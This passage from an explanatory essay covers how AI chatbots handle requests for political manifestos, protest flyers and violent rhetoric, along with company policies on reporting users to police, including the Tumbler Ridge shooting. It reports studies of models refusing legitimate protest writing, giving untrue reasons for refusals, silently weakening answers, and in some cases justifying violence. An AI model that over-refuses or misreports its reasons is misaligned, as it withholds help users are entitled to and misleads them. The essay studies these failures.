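A service can therefore use two thresholds. Above the lower one, a slower model checks the request and the draft together against the policy. ROOST, which promotes open safety tools, notes that pairing a fast classifier with a slower reasoning model is often the better strategy. Above the higher one, the service also withholds the draft until that check is finished. For political writing, the higher threshold should probably apply only to categories such as urging readers to kill, and never to broad ones such as any depiction of violence.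 Zentropi discourages using its filter without human review when the stakes are high.

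## Choosing a reply

When a request gets past the filter, the model can write the text, refuse, or choose from several replies in between. For political writing, one of the replies in between is often better.

OpenAI (2025) works through several useful sample requests in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which it has since revised. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update in August, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) list another on 29 October that adjusted some default behaviours. OpenAI calls the *Model Spec* a target, so its models may not follow every example.

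### Six replies

These run from the most help to the least.

1. Write it in full. The user gets a text with all its anger, and the model doesn't have to judge the cause. This is the right reply to most requests for a manifesto.

2. Write it and flag a legal or factual risk. The text stays as strong as before, and a note beside it warns the user about, say, an accusation they may be unable to prove. The note protects the writer, who will face the consequences. It can't rescue a text that shouldn't exist. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model writes a recruiting pamphlet for the Islamic State after saying that it doesn't endorse the group, and OpenAI counts this as a violation.

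3. Write it without one element and say so. This suits a sound text with one bad line. OpenAI's example is an advertisement for a roommate that excludes white people. The model writes a lively advertisement without the exclusion and explains why it left it out. If it said nothing, the user might publish the text without noticing the change, and couldn't object to it.

4. Ask a question. A question can clear up an ambiguous line, and the user keeps control of what the text says.

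5. Decline the text but discuss the grievance. Someone who wants a leaflet urging arson may have a real complaint about wages or fishing rights. Discussing it gives him somewhere to take the complaint other than to people who agree with the arson.

6. Decline and turn to the person's safety. This is for conversations that suggest the user may be about to hurt himself or others. The text hardly matters by then.

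OpenAI restricts the fourth reply. Under its October 2025 text, a model should never ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If the intent is unclear and nothing else rules the request out, the model should usually assume good intent and comply. The rule makes sense for most requests. The model can still ask the fishermen whom they mean by "them", since the answer improves the flyer and the model can write the rest in the meantime. But the rule seems too strict for the man who wants people to read his polite letter after Friday.

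### From refusing to partial help

Developers used to train models mainly to choose between full help and a flat refusal, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how brittle this was. They gave OpenAI's o3 the same technical question about igniting a fireworks material in two wordings. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but gave a one-line refusal to the one that began "Tell me how".

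Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed "safe completions" instead, a training method in which the answer is judged rather than the person asking. The model learns to answer directly, give only general help that stays within the rules, or decline politely with a brief reason and an alternative. If the user clearly states an intent to do harm, it should decline to give even general information.

In the final stage of training, the model gets a reward for each answer. Other models score the answer's safety, s, and its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. An answer can be helpful by doing the task or by serving the user's interests in some other way. Suppose a user wants a leaflet telling readers to burn a hostel (the scores are invented):

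- The leaflet itself: h = 0.9, s = 0, reward 0.
- A bare refusal: h = 0.1, s = 1, reward 0.1.
- A refusal with a usable letter to the fisheries ministry: h = 0.5, s = 1, reward 0.5.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with this method, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so a second pair of models that differed only in their safety training is better evidence. In that pair, safe completions improved safety on the unclear prompts and left it about the same on the malicious ones. Human reviewers judged the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one's in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the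 old one's.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of the gain comes from how the scale is defined, since a bare refusal scores 1 and adding some safety education raises it to 2, even if the user has no use for it.

It is less clear how well the method suits manifestos. More than half of the prompts were about illicit wrongdoing, and the study gives no separate results for extremist writing. OpenAI's test for wrongdoing is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, and a model can often pass it by leaving out the details. A recruiting pamphlet has no such details, and a vaguer pamphlet is still propaganda. The model can, however, leave out a particular element, such as a call to violence.

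The reward could also teach a model to water down advocacy writing. If the scoring model misclassifies an angry leaflet by tenants as a mild violation and gives it s = 0.6, the full-strength version can receive a reward of at most 0.6, while a toned-down version with h = 0.7 and s = 1 receives 0.7.

Users may not object to this. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine a benign or malicious reason for a question and then rate a prepared reply. Partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. But these answers were deliberately vague or incomplete and never said so, which Zheng and colleagues call an "illusion of compliance". People presumably mind less when they don't know something is missing. The nurses would mind if they found out at the march that their declaration no longer accused anybody. The study is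 good evidence for partial help but not for hiding what the model left out. Participants liked full compliance best even when their imagined reason was malicious, so their satisfaction doesn't show which reply was right.

Other researchers are trying to improve refusals without changing when models refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers the wording of a refusal towards an explanation and a constructive alternative.

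### Good and bad refusals

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues classify refusals in three layers: what the reply does, what reason it gives, and how it is phrased. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and used another model to label the 3,200 responses, after checking its labels against those of two human coders. In 77% of cases, the model replied but didn't do what the user had asked. The table shows the reasons given in those replies; its wording is invented.

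| Reason | Share of refusals | Typical wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics: the request is harmful, wrong or illegal | 70% | "I won't write this because it encourages people to hurt others." |
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| Policy: the company's rules forbid it | 6% | "My guidelines don't allow this." |
| Capacity: the model isn't able to do it | 1% | "I don't have access to that information." |

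Models offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and provided an alternative in 39%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

Li and colleagues criticize moral judgement most where it could do harm. About 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm presented the request as wrong, although people considering either may already feel ashamed. Sympathy can be judgemental too. When a prompt asked how to injure someone with a knife, one model advised the user to see a mental health professional if he was thinking of harming others. Li and colleagues think such concern can imply that the user is ill and provoke him.

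Suppose the user who wanted the hostel leaflet gets this reply:

> I can't help with that because promoting violence is unethical. If you are struggling with violent urges, I encourage you to seek professional help.

The reply condemns the user, recites a principle that would fit any request, hints that he is ill and offers him nothing. A better one is just as firm:

> I won't write this, because people sleep in that building. If you want the trawlers out of the bay, here is a letter asking the ministry to suspend their licences.

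The letter follows. This reply also gives an ethical reason, but one about the act, not the user's character. The alternative has to be safe as well as useful. The model shouldn't offer to write the flyer for Saturday's gathering instead, because this user has just said what he wants a crowd to do.

An alternative can also fail to give the user anything close to what they asked for. In one example from an OpenAI document, a user wants posts that stir up anti-government feeling among young British adults by playing on their economic worries. The model declines to target an age group and offers posts about personal finance and the British economy. Offering anti-government posts for the general public, which the same document allows, would be more useful.

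Li and colleagues analysed only what the models wrote, so they can't show that users react more favourably to the better kind of refusal. They also chose prompts that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, so their results don't cover refusals of legitimate requests.

The seven requests below are invented, and the replies are judgement calls. Reasonable people disagree, and company rules differ, on three of them: the blockade, the armed resistance and the leaflet about migrants.

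### A rent strike

Forty households in a damp tower block want a declaration that they will stop paying rent on 1 March. They want it to sound furious and call the landlord a parasite.

The model should base its reply on what the tenants' text asks people to do, which is to withhold rent. It should write the text in full and leave out the landlord's side. In a separate note, it should warn the tenants that withholding rent can lead to eviction in many places, and that the claim about a forged safety certificate could bring a libel suit if it is false. If the tenants want to print the landlord's home address and suggest a visit at night, the model should omit that part and tell them it has done so.

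Some training may push a model towards a softer draft. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that Anthropic has trained into Claude since early 2024. One is that Claude does not generate rhetoric that could "sow division" or serve as propaganda. Taken literally, this would exclude most manifestos. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later constitution, which allows Claude to argue one side when a user asks.

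### A declaration of independence

A user wants to declare their mountain region independent and list charges against the central government, in the style of the 1776 US Declaration of Independence.

The reply depends on how the text proposes to make the region independent. A text that claims a right to secede and calls for a referendum is ordinary advocacy, even if the government would call it sedition, so the model should write it in full. It should also warn the user that some states prosecute people for advocating secession, and point out any date or treaty that looks wrong.

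The American Declaration of Independence also claims the power to wage war. That line is harmless in a pastiche, but it could be a threat in a region with an active militia, and in that case the model should ask what the user means by it. If the declaration orders everyone who speaks the majority language to leave by summer, the model should decline to write that, because it calls for expelling a people.

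### An unlawful blockade (disputed)

Farmers want a call to block the road to a port with their tractors for one day, without a permit.

The case for writing it is that peaceful lawbreaking has a long and often honourable history, and models are bad at recognising when a rule deserves to be broken. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) sent 18 versions of various models 1,290 invented requests for help with breaking a rule. When the rule was unjust, illegitimate or unfairly applied, or the user had a good reason to break it, the models withheld help 75.4% of the time. In more than half of those replies, the model had considered the case against the rule and declined anyway. But these were requests for practical help, and the researchers deliberately left out requests to draft complaints, so models may well be more willing to write a public appeal.

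The case for declining is that a model shouldn't choose which laws people obey, particularly when drivers and port workers bear the consequences. The same study gives this argument some support, because Grok 4 was the most willing to help break bad rules, at 58%, but also helped with 33.5% of requests to break good ones. Several companies forbid promoting unlawful acts, and under the October 2025 *Model Spec*, models should refuse when a user indicates an illicit aim.

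On balance, the model should write the call, whether or not it agrees with the farmers, because the blockade is nonviolent, public and short. A model can check for these features whatever the cause. It should also warn that people who take part risk arrest, and it might suggest a line about letting ambulances through. The answer would be different for a blockade of a hospital, or if the farmers asked how to stop the police from clearing the road, because answering would be practical help with an offence.

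If the company's rules forbid the text, the model should give them as its reason for refusing, because a lecture on the rule of law would present a company's choice as a moral fact. Only 6% of the refusals in Li and colleagues' study gave a reason of this kind.

### Armed resistance to a dictatorship (disputed)

The exile who wanted a pamphlet about past rebels now wants an essay defending the people fighting the current ruler, a general who has cancelled elections and had protesters shot.

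People have defended resistance to tyrants for centuries, and a model that always declines to defend it favours whoever holds power. Pattison and colleagues found that models helped most often when the authority behind a rule was illegitimate, but even then they helped in only 32.9% of cases. Their cases were all obvious injustices, so the study doesn't show how models handle disputed ones.

The main objection is that the model can't verify much of what the exile says. Many people who plan political violence call their government a tyranny, and they could use the essay too by changing the names. Publishing the essay might also be illegal in Britain, and OpenAI gives its models no test for telling a liberation movement from a terrorist group.

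A model with a search tool can at least check whether the general cancelled the elections. After that, the reply depends on whom the essay says it is right to fight. The model could defend a right to resist the forces that are doing the shooting, leave out any appeal to join a group or carry out an attack, and tell the user that it left this out. It should decline if the user wants to justify killing civilians or names an official as a target. If the ruler won a fair election, the argument's premise is false, and the model should discuss the user's grievance instead. If the dictatorship fell fifty years ago, the model can write the essay in full.

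### Migrants as "vermin" (disputed)

A user wants a leaflet demanding lower immigration quotas. It includes complaints about rents and wages and describes migrants as vermin four times, but it doesn't call for violence.

The deciding feature is the dehumanization. The model should write the leaflet as forcefully as the user likes on quotas, rents and wages, but leave out "vermin" and tell the user so at the start of its reply.

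Some people would write the whole leaflet. It is lawful in the United States, and leaving the word out prevents little because the user can put it back in a few seconds. Companies' rules also differ. Meta's leaked internal standards allowed some demeaning statements. OpenAI bans dehumanizing language about protected groups, and its list of examples includes race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, but not immigration status.

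Others would refuse to write any of the leaflet, because a polished version makes the user more persuasive and he will probably restore the word. That is a real drawback of helping. But refusing the whole leaflet would treat a common opinion about immigration as hatred, and people who hold that opinion would reasonably conclude that the model is biased against them. Leaving out one word hardly burdens the user, but it also prevents little, because he can easily put the word back.

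The reply would change in several cases. If a history teacher wants to show a class how such language works, the model can give a quotation with an explanation. An insult aimed at smuggling gangs can stay. If every sentence depends on the image of vermin, removing it leaves nothing to write, so the model should decline and talk about rents instead. If the user adds that everybody knows what to do with vermin, the leaflet hints at killing, and the model should decline the whole request.

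### A villain's manifesto

The novelist wants the speech in which her villain persuades his followers to burn down a ministry.

Because the speech belongs to a story, the model should write it in full and make it persuasive. It can base the speaker's appeal on wrongs from the novel, such as a flooded district and the minister who lied about the dam. These details improve the scene and make the speech less useful outside the novel.

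OpenAI's rule on extremist agendas permits discussion in contexts such as news, history and education but doesn't mention fiction. A strict reader might therefore object if a story's villain praised a real terrorist group. Using an invented movement instead mostly avoids the problem.

The reply should change if she asks the model to remove the names and format the speech as a leaflet, or to replace the invented minority with a real one. The model should then offer to keep working on the scene and explain why it won't write the separate version.

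### A statement to be found "afterwards"

A user pastes a page and asks for clearer wording. He says people will find the page afterwards, and that it has to explain why he chose the school and the 14th.

If a draft mentions a school and a date, and its writer doesn't expect to be there to explain himself, the model shouldn't edit any of it, even if the writing is perfectly calm. It should tell him plainly why the draft is worrying and ask whether he is thinking of killing himself or hurting anyone. It should urge him to call the emergency services or a crisis line now, or to go to someone who can stay with him, and it should keep talking to him.

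OpenAI's examples support the same approach. When a user says he wants to shoot someone, OpenAI prefers a supportive reply to a bare refusal. It also tells models to respond to strong indirect signs of suicide risk as they would to explicit ones. Asking about the user's plans doesn't conflict with OpenAI's rule on questions, since the model has already declined.

This request could be innocent. For example, a retiring head teacher might write a letter for a time capsule that pupils will open after the school closes on the 14th. If the conversation makes that clear, the model should edit the letter. If the request could be either innocent or dangerous, the model should first ask what is happening on the 14th, which the head teacher could answer in one message. If the user says the request is for a novel only after the model has declined, the model should still decline.

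### Swapping the cause

A model could have a plausible reason for each reply and still be harsher on some causes than on others. A tester can check for this by changing only the cause and seeing whether the reply changes. For example, the tester could replace the farmers in the blockade request with climate activists who plan to block the same road on the same day. The model's draft should be just as forceful and carry the same warning about arrest.

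Anthropic does this with 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach an issue from opposing political sides. A model grades whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether either is a refusal. In November 2025 Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 94% to 97% for two Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Llama 4 refused only 9% of the time, so much of its unevenness must lie in the quality of its replies, which counting refusals alone would miss. The test mainly covers American politics, uses single prompts, and relies on one of Anthropic's own models as the main grader. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a similar effort with prompts meant to resemble everyday use.

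*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses a stricter design that suits protest writing better. Within each topic, it changes only the two cities and the word for the government, so a request about Guangzhou and Chengdu becomes one about Sydney and Melbourne or two generic towns. Separately, it varies whether the request supports or opposes a policy. It also compares peaceful collective action, such as strikes and sit-ins, with solitary research or writing tasks of similar length. A tester can therefore tell whether the country, the political side or the organising made a model refuse more often.

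The comparison can mislead when a reply sounds helpful but doesn't do the task. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one of the replies did this. Replies can also differ by chance. If a model declines 10% of such requests whatever cause they support, it will decline exactly one request in a pair 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so a tester has to repeat each pair many times.

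Some differences come from a rule rather than bias. OpenAI's model leaves "no white people" out of the roommate advertisement but writes "no parents" as asked, because its rule covers race. For the same reason, "migrants" and "landlords" are a poor pair for testing the vermin leaflet, which is better tested with "migrants" and "the native-born".

Consistency is also not enough, because a model can pass the check by refusing to help both the farmers and the climate activists, or by being willing to write a call to arson for either group.

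## When to involve human reviewers or the police

A careful reply isn't enough when a man writes a page about a school and the 14th and says he wants people to find it "afterwards". A chatbot can urge him to call a crisis line, but it can't visit him or warn the school. Staff at the company that runs the chatbot can call the police, and they have to decide when a conversation justifies it.

### From an alert to a report

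OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles a worrying conversation.

1. Automatic alert. Classifiers, reasoning models and hash matching pick out conversations that may break the rules or point to harm.
2. Human review. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on.
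3. Ban. OpenAI closes the account, may close the user's other accounts, and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Deeper investigation. In a small share of cases, staff assess the risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
5. Report to the police. OpenAI makes one when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

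A ban depends on whether a user broke the rules, and a police report on whether the user may be a danger to someone. A user who asks for propaganda may break the rules without endangering anyone. But a reviewer who checked only for violations would dismiss the case of the man with the polite letter about his employer, who may be dangerous without having broken any rule.

Bans are far more common than reports to law enforcement, although the figures here come from different companies and periods. Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts, for all reasons, in the first half of 2025. About 1,000 of the 35,000 appeals succeeded (3%). OpenAI made just over 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

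OpenAI is also adding steps that are milder than calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI closes their teenager's account over violence. Ending chats without human review, however, could easily interrupt a novelist or a historian of massacres.

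### The stated thresholds

In 2025 OpenAI said it might call the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Futurism's Noor Al-Sibai reported that many users were furious to learn that the company scanned their conversations at all. The 2026 wording, "imminent and credible risk", is nearly the same, but OpenAI now applies it more broadly. A case can qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time.

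Anthropic's wording is broader. Under the privacy policy in force since 10 September 2026, it may share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). The harm doesn't have to be imminent. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the version of 8 July also allowed disclosure to prevent "illegal activity". Read literally, that wording would cover the farmers' tractor blockade. Anthropic is stricter when a government asks for data, and requires valid legal process, such as a warrant, unless an emergency may cause imminent physical harm or death.

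Google and Meta have rules on involving the authorities that apply to their services in general. Google says it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Meta says it works with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety.

These rules leave much to the reviewer's judgment. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold. In the first of two cases he discusses, a user told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned him. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the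 police had not arrested him. In the second case, a Florida woman allegedly wrote that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office and, a day later, that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she told them she used AI like a diary.

Brinsa accepts that Anthropic was right to act on such messages. But if the August threat was imminent, four days was a long time to wait, and if it wasn't, Anthropic was applying some other standard.

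### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school before shooting herself, as Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

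OpenAI has confirmed the main facts about her account. Ann O’Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, set them out in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February:

- In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account, and it went to human reviewers, who considered both a ban and a report to the police.
- OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it, because staff had not found "credible and imminent planning".
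- After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, and gave it to the police. Its system for catching banned users who return had missed it.
- Under the criteria OpenAI used by February 2026, it would have reported the first account.

What was discussed inside OpenAI is less certain. According to AI CERTs, a website that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, nearly a dozen employees wanted to tell the police. Senior policy staff reportedly answered that there was no verified plan or timeline. Several reviewers also worried that wrongful reports would discourage vulnerable people from seeking help. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any disagreement.

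The letter doesn't describe the chats either. Mother Jones reported shooting fantasies and talk of explosives and suicide, but it isn't clear how much of this the reviewers saw in June 2025 or how much came from the second account. That makes their decision hard to judge from outside.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April (TechCrunch). Victims' families had filed seven lawsuits in a federal court in California, and 30 more plaintiffs, including teachers and students, sued in September, bringing the total to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' and families' suits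 (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Days later, the province sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

OpenAI therefore admits that it didn't call the police, but not that the law required it to. Saying that it would report the account today doesn't settle what its duties were in 2025. The claim that a report would have prevented the deaths is also still an allegation. A report would have given the police about eight months to act. But the police have said that officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, so the extra information might not have changed their response.

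### Florida State University

A gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in April 2025. The lawsuit described earlier alleges that ChatGPT failed to connect the worrying chats it had with the accused man over months. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which is not a finding that the company did anything wrong. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were available elsewhere and did not encourage the crime.

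The two cases involve different alleged failures. In Tumbler Ridge, reviewers examined an account and decided not to report it. The Florida complaint is mainly that the system failed to recognise a pattern. A lower threshold for calling the police would help in a case like Florida's only if something first brought the chats to a reviewer.

### What the cases imply for manifestos

In both cases, the strongest reported signs were talk of violence and interest in carrying it out, neither of which depended on political writing. The threats reported to the police in San Francisco and Florida were also plain statements about shooting people. Even in the Pirkkala case, where there was a manifesto, the worrying part was the plan it contained.

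These few cases suggest that reviewers should spend their time on intent and preparation, not on the strength of someone's opinions. They can't show that manifesto requests are harmless, because reporters learned about them through an attack or an arrest, and a user who asked only for propaganda might never have been noticed.

The nurses' declaration should therefore never reach a reviewer just because it is angry. The novelist's speech about burning down a ministry may trigger a filter, but a reviewer who reads the rest of the conversation can dismiss the alert within a minute. The page about the 14th should go to a reviewer immediately, even if the model has already declined to edit it. If nothing in the conversation points to an innocent explanation, such as the retiring head teacher's time capsule, I think the company should call the police that day, because the school can't protect itself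 unless it knows about the danger.

### The case for a lower threshold

Banning a dangerous user without reporting them to the police can leave everyone worse off. The ban doesn't make the person less dangerous, and the company can no longer see what they write unless it finds any new account they open. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI didn't find the next account in time.

The police can learn things that a company can't, because they can visit someone, speak to the family and check whether there are guns in the house. A conversation that looks ambiguous to a reviewer might give an officer who already has two complaints from a school the information they still need. Requiring a target, a method and a time before referring a conversation to the police would exclude many people who are planning real attacks, since they have no reason to tell a chatbot all this.

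Requiring the danger to be imminent is especially hard to defend. The requirement makes sense in *Brandenburg*, where the question is whether to punish a speaker, but a report can be useful months before an attack, while there is still time for treatment or for someone to remove a weapon. OpenAI became aware of the Tumbler Ridge account about eight months before the attack, well before the danger was imminent.

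### The case against

Even careful human review would not remove all the false alarms. If reviewers dismissed 99% of the roughly 10,000 harmless people flagged in the earlier hypothetical example, the company would still report about 100 of them, along with at most 18 planners. Police would only talk briefly with some of these harmless people at the door, but others might face armed officers, lose a job or go to jail.

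Reporting a user to law enforcement can have serious consequences. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI gives as an example of a useful report. A Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

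If the lawyer is right about the replies, that is a serious flaw. A sentence can look very different when you know that the chatbot had just asked the user to continue a story. Privacy favors sending the police as little as possible, but fairness to the accused requires sending enough of the conversation for them to understand it. A company should probably send the complete exchange around the threat and leave out unrelated conversations.

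People also tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else, including that they are having violent thoughts. If they expect a visit from the police, some will stop talking about it, and then a model can't calm them down or suggest help. Activists would have a reason to avoid the service too. An exile who asks for a defence of armed resistance may be writing something she could lawfully publish in the United States, and it would be odd if her private draft drew police attention when the published essay would not.

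The danger is much greater where the police target the government's critics. OpenAI (2026) answers government requests only if they come with legal process consistent with international human rights norms, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. A government that calls its opponents terrorists could try to use the emergency exception. When the company makes a report on its own initiative, it has no request to examine, so the decision depends even more on its staff's judgment. The Brazilian case also shows that information given to one country's police can reach another's.

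I think a company should still require credible evidence that a user intends to hurt someone, but relax the requirement that the harm be imminent. Political opinions, including support for a rebellion, shouldn't count as such evidence. Where the police persecute critics, somebody who knows the country should review the case before the company reports it. Even then, if a user in a dictatorship says he will shoot the interior minister, a report may save a life and also lead to torture. In less urgent cases, a company could contact a parent or someone the user chose in advance. OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adults choose such a contact.

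OpenAI says its referrals to the police are disrupting violent plots, but outsiders can't tell whether its threshold for making them is right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company doesn't break down the more than 200 referrals by place or outcome, or give a figure for an earlier quarter. OpenAI has promised its first Community Safety Report for early 2027. The most useful information would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger, and what happened to the other people referred.

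### Legal duties to report

Companies usually decide whether to report a threat. Canadian and US laws let them disclose personal data to the authorities in an emergency but don't require it, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article arguing for a legal framework, published by the University of Minnesota's law school. After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's federal government threatened to legislate unless OpenAI made changes, and it brought back an expert panel on online harms, The Logic reported.

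Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, already requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Legislators had in mind services that store users' content, such as social networks, and it is debatable how far the requirement applies to private chatbot conversations.

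Therapists in many US states must act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, and supporters of a wider duty can cite this rule. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions before deciding, while a reviewer usually has only a transcript. American law also requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find. That duty is easier to apply because the material itself is illegal, whereas a threat in a chat could be a plan, a joke or a line from a novel.

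The effects of a law requiring companies to report users would depend largely on its penalties. If a company could be fined for missing an attacker but never for reporting a harmless person, its safest legal option would be to report almost everything. A narrower law could apply only once a human reviewer has found a credible threat to someone's life. It could also protect companies that make a reasonable decision about whether to report, and require all companies to publish how many of their reports turned out to be wrong.

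## Testing for over-refusal and wrongful help

A company can publish sensible rules and still release a model that refuses to help the nurses or encourages someone who wants to kill. Researchers can detect these errors by sending the model many requests and examining its replies. Several groups have done this since 2025, but most of their tests check for only one of the two errors.

### Flyers against repressive governments

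In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which normally reviews Meta's decisions on posts, put seven requests to ten models from six companies. The requests concerned five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely use them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place the Board asked about four targets, such as the leader by name and the government as a whole, and it sent every request five times. Of the 14,000 attempts, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

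Two of the requests were for political criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Models refused 34% of these when the target was in a restrictive place and 14% when it was in a permissive one. They refused flyers more often than limericks. The Board counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal, which seems right because a protester can't use one.

Two other requests involved violence. One asked for a reasoned argument that violence against the target was justified, and the other for a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. Models refused 94% of these requests for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table gives the results for eight of the ten models.

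| Model | Refused criticism, permissive places | Refused criticism, restrictive places | Met violent requests, all places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | under 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% | under 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | under 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | under 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 27% |
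| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 28% |

The two models that never refused to criticise anyone were also the most likely to write about violence. But a model can refuse violent requests without refusing ordinary protest writing. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 4% of requests to criticise permissive governments and more than 97% of the violent requests.

The last column is an imperfect measure of wrongful help. Gemini 3 Flash justified violence 46% of the time when asked to, drawing on arguments found in textbooks, such as the right to revolution, just war theory and the old debate about killing tyrants. Grok 4 Fast did this only 18% of the time but wrote 35% of the violent limericks requested. Some of these texts might be defensible when the target is a dictatorship, as with the exile's essay on armed resistance, but they are much harder to defend when voters can remove the government. A model that took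 this into account would refuse violent requests about permissive places more often, yet most models refused at almost the same rate for permissive and restrictive places. Grok 4 Fast did the opposite, refusing 61% of violent requests about permissive places and 89% about restrictive ones.

### Why the models refused

The models' explanations for refusing were often untrue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the Board that it couldn't write protest flyers about any world leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro gave a similar reason for refusing flyers against Xi Jinping and also wrote all five against Trump. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons don't reliably explain its behaviour. A user who believed them would think a company policy had blocked her request, but no such policy seems to exist.

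Local law can't fully explain the pattern either. Taiwan protects free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests to criticise its authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may treat the whole subject of Taiwan as sensitive because so much writing about it concerns its dispute with China, but the Board doesn't claim to know the cause.

Some of the caution may have been concern for the user. The Board also asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest. When models answered that there were none, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk if the government was restrictive, compared with 12% if it was permissive. Protesting in Thailand or Saudi Arabia is dangerous. The better reply is to write the flyer and add a warning about the law, because whether to take the risk is the user's decision.

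The Board worries that models might not help people in Brisbane make flyers for protests against the Chinese government, even though Australian law allows them. That may well happen, but the Board's test doesn't show it directly. The flyer request placed the protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume the user was there too. A second version with the protest in Brisbane would have settled the question.

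The gap between 34% and 14% is large, but its size is uncertain because it depends on ten places that the Board picked. After accounting for differences between models and places, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. The Board tested only in English. It used developer interfaces with the hosting companies' filters switched off, so someone using an ordinary chatbot might get different results.

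### Opinions and organising

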